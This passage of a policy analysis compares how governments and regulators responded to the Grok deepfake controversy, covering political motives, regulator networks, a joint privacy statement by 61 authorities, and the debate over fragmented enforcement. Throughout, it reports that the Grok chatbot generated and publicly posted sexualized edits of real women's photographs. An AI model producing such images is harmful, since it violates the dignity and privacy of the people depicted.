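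Party politics mattered more in the United States. DiResta and Szóka argue that most Republicans stayed silent because Musk was a major donor and they feared being accused of censorship. They name Senator Ted Cruz as an exception. The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia, who later sued the companies, are both Democrats, which fits the pattern, although these are only two cases.

Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026), in *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement*, concluded that national political concerns drove many of the differences. That is probably true, but it is hard to test because almost any response can be called political afterwards. Trajano thinks religious conservatism is a poor explanation for the three Southeast Asian blocks, because other conservative societies faced similar abuse and did not block Grok. Brazil supports her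 point, since it has more Catholics than the Philippines. She gives more weight to political incentives, international reputation and the governments' experience of blocking.

The fame of the victims explains little about how governments responded. It may bring press coverage, but it does not give an authority the power to act. There is only weak evidence for McGlynn's argument that the Princess of Wales's case moved the British authorities. In other countries, responses were often weaker where a victim was prominent. Swedish leaders responded mainly with condemnation when Grok's users made sexualized images of the country's deputy prime minister. In the United States, federal agencies did very little, although the First Lady had championed the Take It Down Act and was among the people depicted, according to an account quoted by Hendrix and Jahangir. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok without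 pointing to any prominent victim.

### Why regulators acted separately

Starmer tried to coordinate a response with Canada and Australia. According to Digital Watch's *UK considers regulatory action after Grok’s deepfake images on X*, their talks concerned shared regulatory approaches more than immediate bans. Solomon soon denied that Canada was considering a ban, though his office told the Calgary Journal that discussions about the deepfakes were under way. The three countries then acted through different bodies and under different laws.

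The body best placed to coordinate the responses was the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, founded in November 2022. Its *GOSRN Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as a forum where independent regulators share experience and evidence. Its members had discussed deepfakes and nonconsensual images in 2025 and had set up working groups on risk assessment and supervision, but the network cannot open a case or fine a company.

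The network also left out many of the authorities that acted first. It is for independent online safety regulators, but government ministries led the responses in India and Indonesia, and the Cabinet Office led Japan's. The network planned to recruit more members outside Europe in 2026. Jahangir reported that South Korea's content regulator had suggested it might one day lead joint investigations, but members would first need the legal authority to take part. In January the network instead published principles for checking users' ages, which would have done little for adult women whose photographs Grok had edited.

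Data protection authorities managed a larger joint effort. On 23 February, 61 of them issued a statement on AI-made images of real people, published as EDPS's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026). It asks organizations to build strong safeguards, explain what their systems can do and how they may be used, remove harmful images quickly on request, and give children extra protection. The signatories include the authorities of Brazil, Britain, Canada, Ireland and the Philippines. India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia and the United States are missing from the list. (The 61 authorities come from fewer than 61 countries, because the total includes Canadian provinces, Spanish regions and two EU bodies.)

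The statement does not name Grok and is not binding. It commits the authorities only to try to share information where their laws allow it. *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, on why this may not be enough. She pointed to Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that regulators in several countries had pursued separately. She said their experience showed that enforcement abroad was "virtually impossible" without help from authorities in the company's own country. The United States has no federal privacy regulator to provide that help.

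The Clearview case is only partly comparable, because Clearview claimed to have no presence in Europe, while X has its European headquarters in Dublin. The working group behind the statement was also more optimistic, noting that Clearview had left the Canadian market. Still, each authority could act faster alone, because a joint finding against X would have required them to agree on evidence, procedure and law, and some cannot freely share what they collect.

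### Whether fragmentation helped X

*The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that governments were tackling the same harm separately and needed common minimum standards. Trajano adds that uneven rules may leave people unprotected where safeguards are weakest. The network of online safety regulators uses the term "regulatory forum shopping" for a related tactic, in which companies exploit gaps between countries' rules.

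X gave these critics a good example on 14 January, when it promised to geoblock some kinds of image only where they were illegal. There is less evidence that X treated countries very differently in practice, since it made its main changes to Grok worldwide. Fragmentation more clearly harmed victims, because the same bikini edit might support a data protection claim in Brazil but not a criminal case in Japan.

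ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, takes the opposing view in *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco*. It argues that each country should enforce its own laws within its own borders, because legal traditions and standards for speech differ. It also says that a company should answer for images its chatbot generates and posts publicly. But it worries more that one country's content rules will spread to others, and that governments will rush into broad AI laws when existing laws against abuse and harassment would be enough.

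Respect for national law is a good reason not to demand identical rules everywhere. But purely local enforcement works poorly for Grok, because the user and the woman in the picture may be in different countries. The Amsterdam court's order covers such cases, but only because it applies outside the Netherlands, which is the kind of effect ITIF wants governments to avoid.

The variety of responses had practical benefits. India obtained removals within days, while Canada's slower inquiry revealed how little the companies had assessed the risks. A joint investigation might have produced stronger evidence and a clearer standard, but it would probably have started much later than 2 January. Common minimum standards for safeguards would still have allowed these separate actions, and would have made it harder for X to treat a bikini edit as acceptable wherever no law clearly banned it.
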